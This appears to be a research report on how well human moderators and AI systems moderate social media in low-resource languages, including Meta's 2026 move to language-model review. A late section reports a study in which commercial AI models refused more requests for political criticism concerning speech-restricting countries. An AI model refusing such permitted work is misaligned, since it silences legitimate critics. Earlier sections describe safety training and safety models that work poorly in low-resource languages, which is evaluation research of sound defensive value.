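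Transfer between languages can fail completely. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a safety model scored a safe and an unsafe answer to a question about hotwiring cars. The model scored the safe answer clearly higher in English and did reasonably well in Hindi, but in Bodo, a language of northeast India, it scored the unsafe answer higher. Bodo shares a script with Hindi but belongs to a different language family, Sino-Tibetan. It also has much less text, so this comparison can't show how much of the failure is due to linguistic distance.

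Ghosal and colleagues found that average accuracy in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia was 58% when the prompt included solved examples from the small languages alone. Adding examples from larger neighbouring languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, raised it to 64%.

Transfer can also carry over the wrong associations. The Basque word for dove, *uso*, is often a homophobic insult, and Nicholas and Bhatia warn that a model relying on English, where doves suggest peace, might miss it.

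### The review of 207 studies

Lucas and colleagues argue that the main problem is in pre-training, and that later safety training cannot make up for it. They screened 3,100 records and kept 207 studies, of which only 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. They searched only for publications in English, so they may have missed relevant work.

Reward models score a chatbot's possible answers so that training can favour the better ones. Researchers test a reward model by giving it two answers and checking whether it scores the better one higher. The review reports an accuracy of 63 to 66% in high-resource languages and 49 to 50% in low-resource ones, where guessing would get 50%. If the scores are no better than chance, training on them cannot teach a chatbot what to refuse.

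In their review, Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that this figure comes mainly from one study and needs replication. For that study, *The Language Barrier* (2024), Shen, Tan and colleagues machine-translated English training data into other languages for experiments with LLaMA 2, a 2023 model. The low-resource languages were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu. Poor translations may have made good and bad answers harder to tell apart. Lucas and colleagues also say that accuracy stays at chance regardless of model size, but an experiment of this kind cannot establish that.

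Ghosal and colleagues provide partial support. They tested two newer reward models on three datasets in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, after checking the translations by hand. Without added examples, 18 of the 24 results were within 5 percentage points of 50%. But both models were small, with about 3 and 8 billion parameters.

Larger models do much better in languages with more text. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) found in *M-RewardBench* that GPT-4 Turbo chose the right answer about 82 to 85% of the time in every language they tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Ukrainian. *CroCo* (2026) reports that newer reward models do better still on the same test. None of the test's 23 languages has as little text as Bodo or Kamba, so it doesn't measure how well these models do in the smallest languages.

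The evidence that pre-training is to blame is also mixed. Before safety training, LLaMA 2 gave harmful answers at similar rates in high- and low-resource languages (77% and 80%). After Meta's safety training, the rates fell to 36% and 57%, so the training worked less well in low-resource languages. But when Shen and colleagues used a version of LLaMA 2 with extra multilingual pre-training, harmful answers fell by only 2.4 points in both groups, which did not narrow the gap.

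Developers use reward models to train chatbots, not to screen Facebook posts, so the 49 to 50% figure is not an error rate for platform moderation. Lucas and colleagues make this distinction and attribute platforms' moderation failures to classifiers that transfer poorly between languages.

### Scarce data or scarce investment?

Shahid and colleagues argue that platforms' control of data and their weak investment matter as much as the shortage of data. Tamil has about 80 million speakers and Swahili about 100 million, so platforms hold large numbers of posts in both. Industry staff said they could easily access these posts within their companies, but outside researchers had much less access. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts, and TikTok gave data access only to researchers in the United States and Europe. A professor in Tanzania could not get the old or recent posts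 needed to study how hate speech changed between Kenyan elections. Some researchers stopped studying online harm.

The interviews also suggest why companies spend so little. A former Meta employee said that its safety team put the United States first because most revenue came from Western markets. A member of a group of Quechua researchers said that when they approached Google, the company proposed that they work for free. Engineers in Kenya and Tanzania relied on contacts in the United States for processors they could not buy locally.

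Nicholas and Bhatia offer an economic explanation. A company that pays for good public text in Tigrinya also helps its competitors, who can use the same text, so each company has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Academics have little reason to step in, because work on English brings more recognition. This free-rider argument fits public datasets well, but it does not explain why a platform would neglect posts that only it can use. Low expected revenue is a better explanation for that.

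Interviews can't show how much of the error rate these decisions cause, and the researchers recruited some participants through others. Their argument is most convincing for Swahili and Tamil, where the text exists but outsiders can't get it. It is weaker for Quechua, which has about 8 million speakers and probably far fewer posts.

The opposing view is that better multilingual models will solve most of the problem, and recent progress supports it. Azime and colleagues report scores for two generations of Google's Gemma, each with 27 billion parameters, on seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. The older model averaged 81 in English and 44 in the African languages, and the newer one averaged 80 and 53. The gap shrank from 37 points to 27 without a larger model. GPT-4.1's gap was 14 points overall and only 5 on sorting texts by topic, but it was still 21 on judging whether one statement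 follows from another. Tokenizers have improved too. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) shows an Arabic word that GPT-2's tokenizer split into eleven pieces and LLaMA 3.1's split into larger, meaningful units.

Lucas and colleagues reply that scaling favours languages that already have plenty of data, and that tests in English will mostly detect improvements in English. The second point seems right, but the Gemma scores show that a new generation of models can improve more in African languages than in English.

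However, targeted investment has produced some of the smallest gaps and best scores. Examples include the Indian guard model described in *IndicGuard* and the small model trained on African tweets that outscored GPT-4o. Better general models should help most where the difficulty is grammar, spelling or mixed languages. They are less likely to help with new slurs. A model trained before 2022 would have had little chance to learn what *sipangwi* came to mean in that year's election, and the posts that could have been used to train it were on the platforms.

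## How many human moderators does each language have, and how do they work?

Meta, TikTok and YouTube have at least a few moderators for nearly every official language of the European Union. Meta's numbers range from over 3,000 for Spanish to one for Maltese. X, formerly Twitter, has reported having no moderators for about half of these languages. Companies publish no figures for most African and Asian languages. The European figures are public because of an EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). It requires very large platforms to report at least every six months on their moderation teams, including the languages those teams know, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

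### Moderators relative to posts

A count of moderators means little unless we also know how much content they have to cover. Tonneau and colleagues were the first to compare the two, in *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025). They took moderator numbers from the DSA reports of YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn for summer 2023 to autumn 2024 and averaged them for each language. If a company did not list an EU language, they counted that company as having no moderators for it.

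They then estimated how much people post in each language, using 375 million tweets for X and a random sample of about 26,000 videos for YouTube. Software identified the languages, and the researchers corrected its estimates with labels from native speakers. They had no content estimates for the other four companies, so for those the study shows which languages have moderators but not whether the number of moderators fits the amount of content.

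X had 27 moderators per million daily posts in English, according to *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*, a Media Leader trade-press article on the study. Spanish and Arabic had about 7% of the English rate and Portuguese had 9%, or roughly two moderators per million daily posts. Italian had 78 times as many posts as Bulgarian but about the same number of moderators. Only German and Bulgarian had more moderators per post than English, and Bulgarian's rate was high only because X has so few posts in that language.

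YouTube distributed its moderators much more evenly across languages. Most EU languages had more moderators per video than English, though Spanish and Portuguese were notable exceptions. The researchers took these exceptions as a sign that YouTube invests too little in Latin America. Languages spoken mainly in the Global South, such as Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, averaged 55% of English's allocation on YouTube and 7.5% on X.

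Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are not low-resource languages, so a lack of data or speakers can't explain why X had so few moderators for them. The researchers suggest other reasons, including advertising revenue, labour costs, differences in how much harmful content each language has, and uneven pressure from regulators, but they did not test them. They also warn that English is only a baseline for comparison, and that its 27 moderators per million posts may be too few.

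*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation* found that 16 million EU users of X (14% of the total) had no moderator for their national language. Neither did 8 million LinkedIn users (16%) or 7 million Snapchat users (7%). These figures count people by country, not by the language they post in. In the affected countries, an average of 31% of tweets were in the uncovered languages. The rest were in other languages, presumably often English, which X's moderators could read, so the 16 million figure overstates the gap in coverage.

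In a 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues estimated what share of hateful posts on X the company's moderators could review. They used the staffing X reported for August to October 2023 and assumed that 31% of moderation work concerned hate speech, that three people read each post, and that one person can read 100 posts an hour. On those assumptions, moderators could review about 25% of hateful posts in German but only about 1% in Spanish. The team could not make the same estimate for Indonesian or Turkish because X's filing did not include either language.

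### The smaller languages of the EU

The table shows companies' moderator counts for individual languages, taken from two reports. *Is There a Human in the Loop?* (2024), by the Danish government's Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, compared company reports published in April 2024. *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, by INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, used company reports from December 2024 to February 2025. The table gives the earlier figure first, and Meta's numbers cover Facebook and Instagram together.

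| Language | Meta | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 1 → 1 | none listed | none listed |
| Latvian | 2 → 4 | 10 → 22 | 7 → 11 |
| Estonian | 3 → 6 | 7 → 17 | 7 → 10 |
| Slovenian | 7 → 8 | 39 → 37 | 7 → 16 |
| Lithuanian | 6 → 11 | 9 → 19 | 14 → 21 |
| Danish | 6 → 39 | 27 → 15 | 18 → 19 |
| Greek | 23 → 37 | 65 → 50 | 45 → 48 |
| German | 223 → 470 | 837 → 532 | 352 → 250 |
| Spanish | 147 → 3,110 | 515 → 531 | 675 → 543 |
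| English | 98 → 212 | 2,334 → 1,524 | 17,507 → 4,187 |

The Baltic languages gained moderators on all three platforms, even though TikTok's English and German teams shrank by more than a third, but their teams are still very small. Four people who each work 40 hours a week cover 160 of the week's 168 hours, if none of them is ever ill or on holiday. Meta's Latvian reviewers could therefore barely keep one person on duty around the clock for both Facebook and Instagram. Its one Maltese reviewer is off work for more than three-quarters of the week, so a dangerous post could easily appear when no Maltese reviewer is on duty.

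The biggest changes in the table probably have little to do with hiring. Meta is unlikely to have found almost 3,000 new Spanish-speaking reviewers in under a year, and INACH attributes the high figures for Spanish and Portuguese to the use of those languages outside the EU. YouTube's later report lists 5,747 "agnostic" moderators, who mostly review material that can be judged without knowing a particular language, such as adult images. Some of them may previously have been counted as English moderators. The Danish center notes that some platforms count a person once for every language they speak, so a reviewer who handles both Latvian and Lithuanian may appear in both rows.

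In spring 2024, TikTok had one Danish-speaking moderator for about every 52,000 users in Denmark, YouTube had one for every 290,000 and Facebook had one for every 730,000. In Sweden, Facebook had one Swedish-speaking moderator for every 171,000 users. Denmark and Sweden are both rich countries under the same law, so neither wealth nor regulation explains why Facebook had so many fewer moderators per user for Danish than for Swedish. Meta's Danish team has since grown from 6 to 39, although a change in counting could account for some of the increase.

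X is the outlier. Its first DSA report, in 2023, listed 2,294 moderators worldwide. All knew English, but Dutch, Polish, Croatian and Lithuanian had only one moderator each, according to DutchNews.nl's *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). The report included Arabic and Hebrew but not Greek or Swedish, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023).

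A later edition of X's *DSA Transparency Report*, for a six-month period ending in September, lists 1,275 human moderators. Of these, 1,117 have English as their primary language, 15 have Spanish, one has Italian and one has Bulgarian. A few dozen can work in Spanish or Portuguese as a second language. Greek, Polish, Latvian, Croatian and Irish each have one moderator, also as a second language. The report does not include the other 12 official EU languages, such as Dutch, Swedish, Romanian and Hungarian.

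X says that it hires for the languages most common in the reports its moderators review. This can keep a language understaffed, because people have little reason to report posts in Romanian, for example, if nobody who reads Romanian will look at them.

Since July 2025, companies have had to report in a common template, and the first such reports appeared in February 2026. For the first half of 2026, TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for 189 million monthly users in the EU, or about one for every 51,000. That was 64 more than in the previous six months but 41% fewer than the 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Meta has begun to replace some reviewers with AI, so its figures from early 2025 may now be too high. The common template has not made the numbers fully reliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting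 by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found problems with consistency and completeness at all eight platforms it checked.

### Languages without published counts

The DSA requires companies to publish moderator counts only for the EU's official languages, and most publish no others. There are no comparable figures for Hausa, Amharic, Bengali, Burmese or most other African and Asian languages. Information about their moderators appears only in scattered disclosures, such as the Urdu figure in the Oversight Board's ruling on the Taliban news report.

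Meta reports about 15,000 reviewers covering more than 80 languages. If these are the same workforce as in the DSA counts, about a third of them cover Spanish and Portuguese, and some 10,000 cover everything else, which would be an average of roughly 125 per language. Most small languages probably have far fewer, given that German has 470 and Latvian has four.

Estimates like this can't show whether a platform has two moderators who read Tigrinya or fifty, or whether companies have improved their staffing. If Meta doubled its Somali team, for example, nobody outside the company could confirm it.

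### How moderators work

Elswah and colleagues offer the broadest account of moderation work outside Europe. They spent 18 months studying Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit. They surveyed 562 frequent social media users and interviewed moderators, activists, creators and company staff. The evidence for any one language is fairly thin. The Tamil part, for example, had 147 survey responses and 17 interviews, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation*. Companies also discourage moderators from talking to researchers, so those who agreed may not be typical.

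Many of the moderators work for outsourcing companies rather than the platforms. Four companies, Teleperformance, Majorel, Sama and Concentrix, dominate the market in these languages. The study found that moderators were often overworked and underpaid, with long hours of disturbing content, few breaks and little psychological support. Other research it cites describes strict quotas for the number of posts reviewed. Such quotas leave little time to look up an unfamiliar word or ask a colleague about it.

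Companies often gave moderators from one country posts from the whole region, so moderators had to review unfamiliar dialects. Some moderators received English-language posts from all over the world just because they knew basic English. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, instead gives moderators posts in their native language. Users were largely satisfied with the results, although it is unclear whether a much larger platform could do the same.

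The platforms' rules also make moderation harder. Most large platforms apply one set of rules worldwide, which ignores local meanings but makes it easier to resist government interference. TikTok adapts its rules on cultural matters to each region. This can make the rules easier for local moderators to apply, but it has sometimes created obstacles for users who wanted to challenge local norms that violated their rights.

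Users in all four groups worried about hate speech that stayed up. Tamil and Quechua speakers were especially concerned about wrongful removals, and more often believed that companies wanted to silence them. Some people in the Andes had started to post in Quechua instead of Spanish because they found that nobody moderated it. The lack of moderators protected speech that they feared a platform would otherwise remove, but it would also protect threats made in Quechua.

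Bereket Tsegay, who worked as a moderator at TikTok's Kenyan hub, has described reviewing videos in languages he did not know. He spoke Amharic but received videos in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and dozens of other languages. He usually left a video up if the images looked harmless and nobody had reported it, and he took it down if many people had reported it. The *Christian Science Monitor* published his account in March 2026, and Chamisa (2026) retells it in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*.

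Tsegay's method would leave up some harmful videos and remove some legitimate ones. A spoken call to attack a neighbouring village would stay up if only sympathisers saw it, and people who disliked a journalist could get a legitimate video removed by reporting it together. Officially, a human would still have reviewed both videos.

This account comes only from Chamisa, who has a commercial interest in the problem because he founded a company that builds moderation tools for African languages. TikTok told the *Monitor* that it combines technology with human moderators across many languages and keeps expanding its coverage. The company declined to say which African languages its AI tools cover.

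### Review through machine translation

A leaked Facebook document from 2022 showed that the company had too few moderators for some languages and used Google Translate to translate borderline posts into English for English-speaking reviewers. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Lien and Vishwanath (2025) tested whether this use of machine translation could change the reviewers' decisions.

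The researchers took four short Mandarin texts from the document, along with Facebook's translations. Facebook had translated one text, which the researchers translate as "You go die", as "Monkey", and another, meaning "Devious woman", as "thief". They showed the English versions to people in the United States and the originals to Mandarin speakers in Taiwan, and asked whether each text broke rules against hate speech, violent content or sexual content. They mixed in five harmless texts, such as a birthday greeting, and dropped anyone who said two or more of these broke the rules. That left 175 people in the English group and 88 in the Mandarin group.

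The groups' judgements differed by more than chance would explain. This is unsurprising when a translation like "Monkey" drops the death wish in the original, because an English-speaking reviewer then cannot detect it. Translation could also make harmless text look threatening. In the third text, the word for die-hard fans became "Die loyal fans", which an American might read as a threat. The researchers thought the phrase was a jibe at a particular person's supporters, but the same characters are also commonly used to mean devoted fans.

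The experiment does not show how much of the difference came from translation. Americans and Taiwanese may disagree about what a platform should allow even when they understand a text in the same way. One possible sign of this is that 36% of the English group failed the check on the harmless texts, compared with 12% of the Mandarin group. Lien and Vishwanath had an accurate English translation of each text but did not show it to anyone. If they had shown it to a second group of Americans, they could have separated the effect of bad translation from that of different standards.

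Four phrases are also too few to estimate an error rate, and the participants were ordinary users with no training in Facebook's rules. Translation software has improved since 2022, so it might translate the same phrases better today. But it has far more text to learn from in Mandarin than in Tigrinya or Quechua, and the earlier evidence on Igbo suggests that machine translation still performs poorly in languages with little text.

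Moderators who read a post in its original language can still miss references to local politics. Lien and Vishwanath cite a Facebook manager who said that most reviewers of Mandarin posts worked in Singapore, although many of the posts came from Taiwan and Hong Kong.

### Myanmar and Ethiopia

Elswah and colleagues name Myanmar and Ethiopia's Tigray region among the places where failures of moderation led to violence. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese. Facebook was already a main source of news in Myanmar, and posts calling the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, dogs or invaders stayed up for long periods. In 2017 an army campaign of killing and burning drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

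United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful tool for people spreading hatred and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. They left open how much of the violence resulted from posts and called for an independent investigation. Facebook admitted it had not done enough and hired dozens of Burmese speakers. Critics later accused it of removing legitimate speech as well.

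There is good evidence that Facebook had far too few people who could read Burmese and that hate speech spread on the platform. It is much less clear that more reviewers would have prevented killings, because the army planned and carried out the attacks and had other ways to spread propaganda.

Public evidence about staffing is weaker for Ethiopia, where war broke out in Tigray in November 2020. Facebook's systems covered only a few of the country's more than 70 languages. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told the US Senate in 2021 that the platform was fanning ethnic violence there. Fact-checkers described spending hours searching by hand for dangerous Amharic posts during periods of political tension. Chamisa argues that Facebook should have done this work itself.

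In December 2021, more than a year into the war in Ethiopia, the Oversight Board urged Meta to commission an independent assessment of how people had used its platforms to spread hate there and whether its language capabilities for the country were adequate. A lawsuit in Kenya alleges that Facebook posts led to the murder of a Tigrayan professor in 2021. To establish that, the court would need evidence about the killers' motives as well as Meta's staffing.

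## What happens when large language models replace human reviewers?

In 2026 Meta began handing much of its reviewers' work to large language models, which it says make fewer mistakes than people. That may well be true on average, but Meta has published nothing to show whether it is true in Amharic or Sinhala. Some of its employees say the models have particular trouble outside English.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can review posts in roughly the way a person does. Given a post and the written rule, it answers whether the post breaks the rule and can give a reason. An ordinary classifier only produces a score, and it needs labelled examples of each kind of violation. The language model has already learned many languages from general text, so a platform can use it even in a language where nobody has labelled any posts.

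### Meta's change in 2026

Meta had been moving toward replacing human reviewers with language models for about a year. In 2025 it said that language models were starting to outperform humans in some policy areas, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a test in which a language model detected fake celebrity accounts better than both reviewers and existing software.

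The main announcement came in March 2026, when Meta said in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that it would rely less on outside contractors. It planned to deploy the new systems "over the next few years", wherever they consistently did better than its current methods. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that have supplied reviewers.

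The change seems to have gone faster than that. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) retells a June report in the *Financial Times* that language models had already taken over about half of requests for human review at Meta. The company planned for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources said the main aim was to save billions of dollars to help pay for Meta's AI investments, but Meta denies that this was the aim. *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that in the spring Meta had also cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people to other work.

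Heise expects contractors to lose work first. This matters for smaller languages because many of their moderators work for outsourcing companies. But Meta has not broken down the lost jobs by language, so the effect on moderation in languages such as Tamil or Swahili is unknown.

It is harder to tell what other platforms have done. TikTok's count of moderators for the EU has fallen sharply, but we can't tell from that whether language models took over the work. X cut much of its safety staff after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, but we can learn little from those cuts about replacing moderators with a language model rather than just losing them.

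### The case for the change

For many languages, platforms have no human reviewer who knows the language and could be replaced by a model. Meta closed the user reports about the Kurdish election recording without review, and a moderator at TikTok's Kenyan hub had to judge videos in languages he didn't know. A model with only moderate ability in Sorani or Luo might have done better in both cases.

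Meta also says it can increase the new systems' capacity in any language as needed. If war breaks out in a region, a platform that wants to add human reviewers has to find and train people who read the local language, and it may have to compete for them with aid agencies and news organisations. A model that already handles the language can go from a thousand posts a day to a million as soon as the company pays for the computing.

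Another advantage is consistency, since two human reviewers may read the same rule differently. Guidance in different languages can also fall out of step. Meta had not updated its Urdu guidance five months after changing a rule in English. A language model could apply the new English rule to Urdu posts on the first day, though probably less accurately than to English posts, judging by Abdullahi and colleagues' results in African languages.

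The new systems would also take over repetitive reviews of graphic material, which would spare human reviewers some of the most disturbing work, but some of those reviewers will lose their jobs.

The co-chairs of the Oversight Board accept much of this case. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, their response to the March announcement, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues hoped for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in low-resource languages. Published tests make better moderation a reasonable hope for some of these languages. OpenAI's o3 did about as well in Tamil as in Mandarin, but the test used short sentences that were easier than real posts. On real tweets, GPT-5.1 had low precision even in major languages.

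### What the 98% figure covers

Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online. That figure is a share of people, but Aswad and colleagues report it as a share of the languages those people speak. This would be a much bolder claim, because most of the world's languages have few speakers.

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that about 6 billion people were online in 2025, so the remaining 2% would be about 120 million people. The number who use an uncovered language could be much higher, because Meta doesn't explain how it counts people who speak more than one language. If Meta counts a Quechua speaker in Peru as covered because she also speaks Spanish, it could reach 98% without covering Quechua.

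Meta's comparison with the roughly 80 languages it covered before may also overstate the gain. Meta has not listed the languages in either announcement, but if the earlier 80 were the most widely used, they already covered most people online, and Meta may have added many languages but relatively few people. The additions would still be valuable, since those people had the least coverage before.

Coverage also doesn't measure accuracy, since a language model will usually return an answer whether or not it has interpreted the post correctly. In its fuller account of the change, Meta says the new systems can follow regional code words and slang. But its example is a fake sporting-goods site, which the system recognised from a real logo, very low prices and a suspicious web address, none of which requires knowledge of slang.

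The other early results also provide little evidence about smaller languages. Meta reports that the systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and reduced user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. The systems also found twice as much sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Recognizing solicitation depends on the words used, but Meta doesn't say which languages it tested.

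Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with a fall in nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. A model can recognise most nudity without processing any text, so we can't infer much from this fall about how well models detect hate speech in Hausa.

### What 13% fewer mistakes could mean

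Meta has said since at least June that, on average, its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing the rules and find 10% more actual violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reproduces a November statement to the *Guardian* in which Meta cites the same figures. If both figures hold, the models make fewer errors of both kinds than reviewers do, which a platform cannot achieve just by moving a threshold.

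But the statement doesn't give the error rates behind these percentages. According to Meta's enforcement report, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026. If human reviewers were correct in about 91% of their removals, Meta's figures would imply about 92 or 93% for the models. This is only a rough guide, because the published rates combine decisions by people and software. An improvement of that size is small compared with some differences between languages, such as the 17-point gap between HaloGuard 2.0's miss rates for harmful responses in English and Hindi.

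A platform's average accuracy can also improve while its accuracy in a small language gets worse. In an invented example, 5% of the platform's decisions concern posts in small languages, and human reviewers are wrong 10% of the time in every language.

| Illustration | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large languages | 950,000 | 95,000 (10%) | 76,000 (8%) |
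| Small languages | 50,000 | 5,000 (10%) | 11,000 (22%) |
| All languages | 1,000,000 | 100,000 (10%) | 87,000 (8.7%) |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but more than twice as many in the small languages. There is no evidence that this has happened at Meta. The model could also make fewer mistakes in small languages, especially where the previous reviewers did not know the dialect. Meta could show which is true for each language by publishing its test results.

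Meta may not have results for all of these languages. Before deploying a model, it compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, which it can't do in a language where it has no reviewers. Those languages stand to gain most from the change, but Meta would have to hire competent readers to find out whether it had worked.

According to Heise, the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. These decisions are presumably scarce in languages with few reviewers, and they may include mistakes by moderators who did not understand the dialect.

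The *Financial Times* reported that Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation but recently told staff to switch to Meta's own model, Muse Spark. Two models with the same average performance can be weak in different languages, so a test of Gemini in Burmese would not show how well Muse Spark performs in Burmese.

Better removal figures might not show how well language models replace human reviewers in low-resource languages. On Instagram, the share of removals that were correct rose from just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92% by mid-2026. Language models may have helped, but Meta had also been making its older automated systems more selective since January 2025. These figures are worldwide, so a language with few posts barely affects them. They also cover only what Meta removed, not the threats it left up.

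Meta measures the prevalence of violating content to estimate how much it leaves up. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company will use AI for this measurement too. If the same kind of model both enforces the rules and checks the results, it can make the same mistake twice. A model that failed to recognize how Kenyans used *sipangwi* in 2022 would leave up posts that used the word that way and then count them as acceptable.

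Neither of Meta's accounts of the new systems gives accuracy by language. The DSA requires companies to report the accuracy of automated moderation by language, but only for official EU languages. For languages such as Hausa, Amharic or Bengali, no platform appears to have published error rates for the language models that do its reviewers' work.

### Employees' accounts of wrongful removals

In November 2026 Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the new tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and quickly remove legitimate posts. According to bdnews24.com's summary of the newspaper's report, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), layoffs had shrunk some moderation groups by half or two-thirds. One employee repeatedly tried to contact teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

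The *Financial Times* had heard similar complaints in June. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, one insider said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that such a fast rollout needed more oversight. Employees also said that Meta had too few measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects that criticism.

These employees can see mistakes that outsiders can't, and the two newspapers' reports agree. But people whose colleagues have just lost their jobs may notice a model's mistakes more than its successes. The retellings by bdnews24.com and Harrison Dupré also give no error rates and don't name any language in which the tools fail. The accounts are a good reason to ask Meta for figures by language, but they can't replace those figures.

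Outside counts point the same way but are hard to interpret. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. Some of the rise could be because more people know about the group and report to it, and the new systems only began to roll out in March. The totals also aren't broken down by language.

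*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the wrongful ban of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. The business had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

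Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts in the *New York Times* report that Constantin draws on. These cases therefore aren't evidence against the new models, and Constantin doesn't connect any of them to a small language. But they show how important the appeal is. Meta promised in March that people would make the final decision when users appeal the loss of an account. Constantin describes Hanson's appeal as automated.

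If the same model reviewed a post a second time, it would often repeat its mistake, because it would still lack the same knowledge. Human reviewers can repeat a mistake too, as both Urdu reviewers did with the newspaper's report on the Taliban. But one reviewer's misunderstanding affects only the posts that person sees. A model that misreads a common Hausa phrase may misread it in every post, and the platform no longer employs the Hausa speakers who could notice the pattern.

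### Fears of missed incitement in South Asia

South Asian critics worry more about harmful posts that stay up. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, argues that the cuts weaken teams that were already too small to prevent violence. In Sri Lanka, false stories and anti-Muslim propaganda spread on Facebook before and during riots in 2018 that reportedly killed three people and destroyed 232 homes. A consultancy that Meta hired later found that Facebook had had only two reviewers for posts in Sinhala.

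The Sri Lankan case supports APC's view that a platform needs people who read the language. It can also support Meta's view, because a model that handled Sinhala fairly well could have checked far more posts than two people. Facebook had neither enough staff nor a capable model in 2018, so we can't tell from the riots which would have helped more.

In a 2024 test in India, investigators sent Meta 22 ads that insulted Muslims or called for their elimination, written in English and four Indian languages. Meta approved 14, and then three more after small changes that left the message intact. Meta reviews ads mainly with automated tools, so the failure was largely the software's. But the result applies to the software of 2024, and APC does not say whether Meta caught more of the English ads. Repeating the test now, with matched ads in each language, would cost little and reveal more about missed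 incitement than any of Meta's published averages.

### The Oversight Board's work on language models

In their March response, Aswad and colleagues warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones". Meta has since given the average figures of 13% and 10%.

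In July, Meta's Oversight Board published a study of ten commercial AI models from six providers. The models refused an average of 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for countries that protect it better, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*. The study tested chatbot requests rather than moderation decisions, and compared countries rather than languages. The refusal rates alone don't show whether models would be as cautious when moderating, but if they were, they might remove more criticism of governments in the places where critics have the fewest other outlets.

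On 1 October the Oversight Board opened a broader inquiry, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It is asking the public for evidence on how well language models moderate content in low-resource languages, how they compare with classifiers and human reviewers, and how to audit them. The Board plans to publish guidance for all companies that use such models. The guidance will draw partly on the Board's early access to Meta's new system, but that access is confidential, so the guidance may not include error rates by language, which outsiders lack.

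## Which languages do fact-checkers and crowd-written notes reach?

Professional fact-checkers work in about 70 languages, while community notes on Facebook and Instagram are available in six. X accepts notes in more than six languages but publishes hardly any in some widely spoken ones. Funding for professional fact-checking is shrinking, and Meta, one of the largest funders, hopes to replace fact-checkers with community notes in much of Latin America.

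### How a fact-check is made and spread

Outside the United States, Meta pays independent organisations to check posts on its platforms. Meta's *How fact-checking works* describes the process. Software suggests posts that may be false, using signals such as user reports and comments that express disbelief, and fact-checkers also find posts themselves. They may call sources, look up public data or test whether a photo is authentic. They can then rate a post as false, altered, partly false, missing context, satire or true. Meta adds a notice to posts with any of the first four ratings and shows false and altered posts to far fewer people.

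Fact-checkers can't rate every copy of a rumour, so Meta's software looks for posts that are identical or nearly identical to a rated one and adds the notice to those too. It generally doesn't add the notice to posts that make a similar claim in different words.

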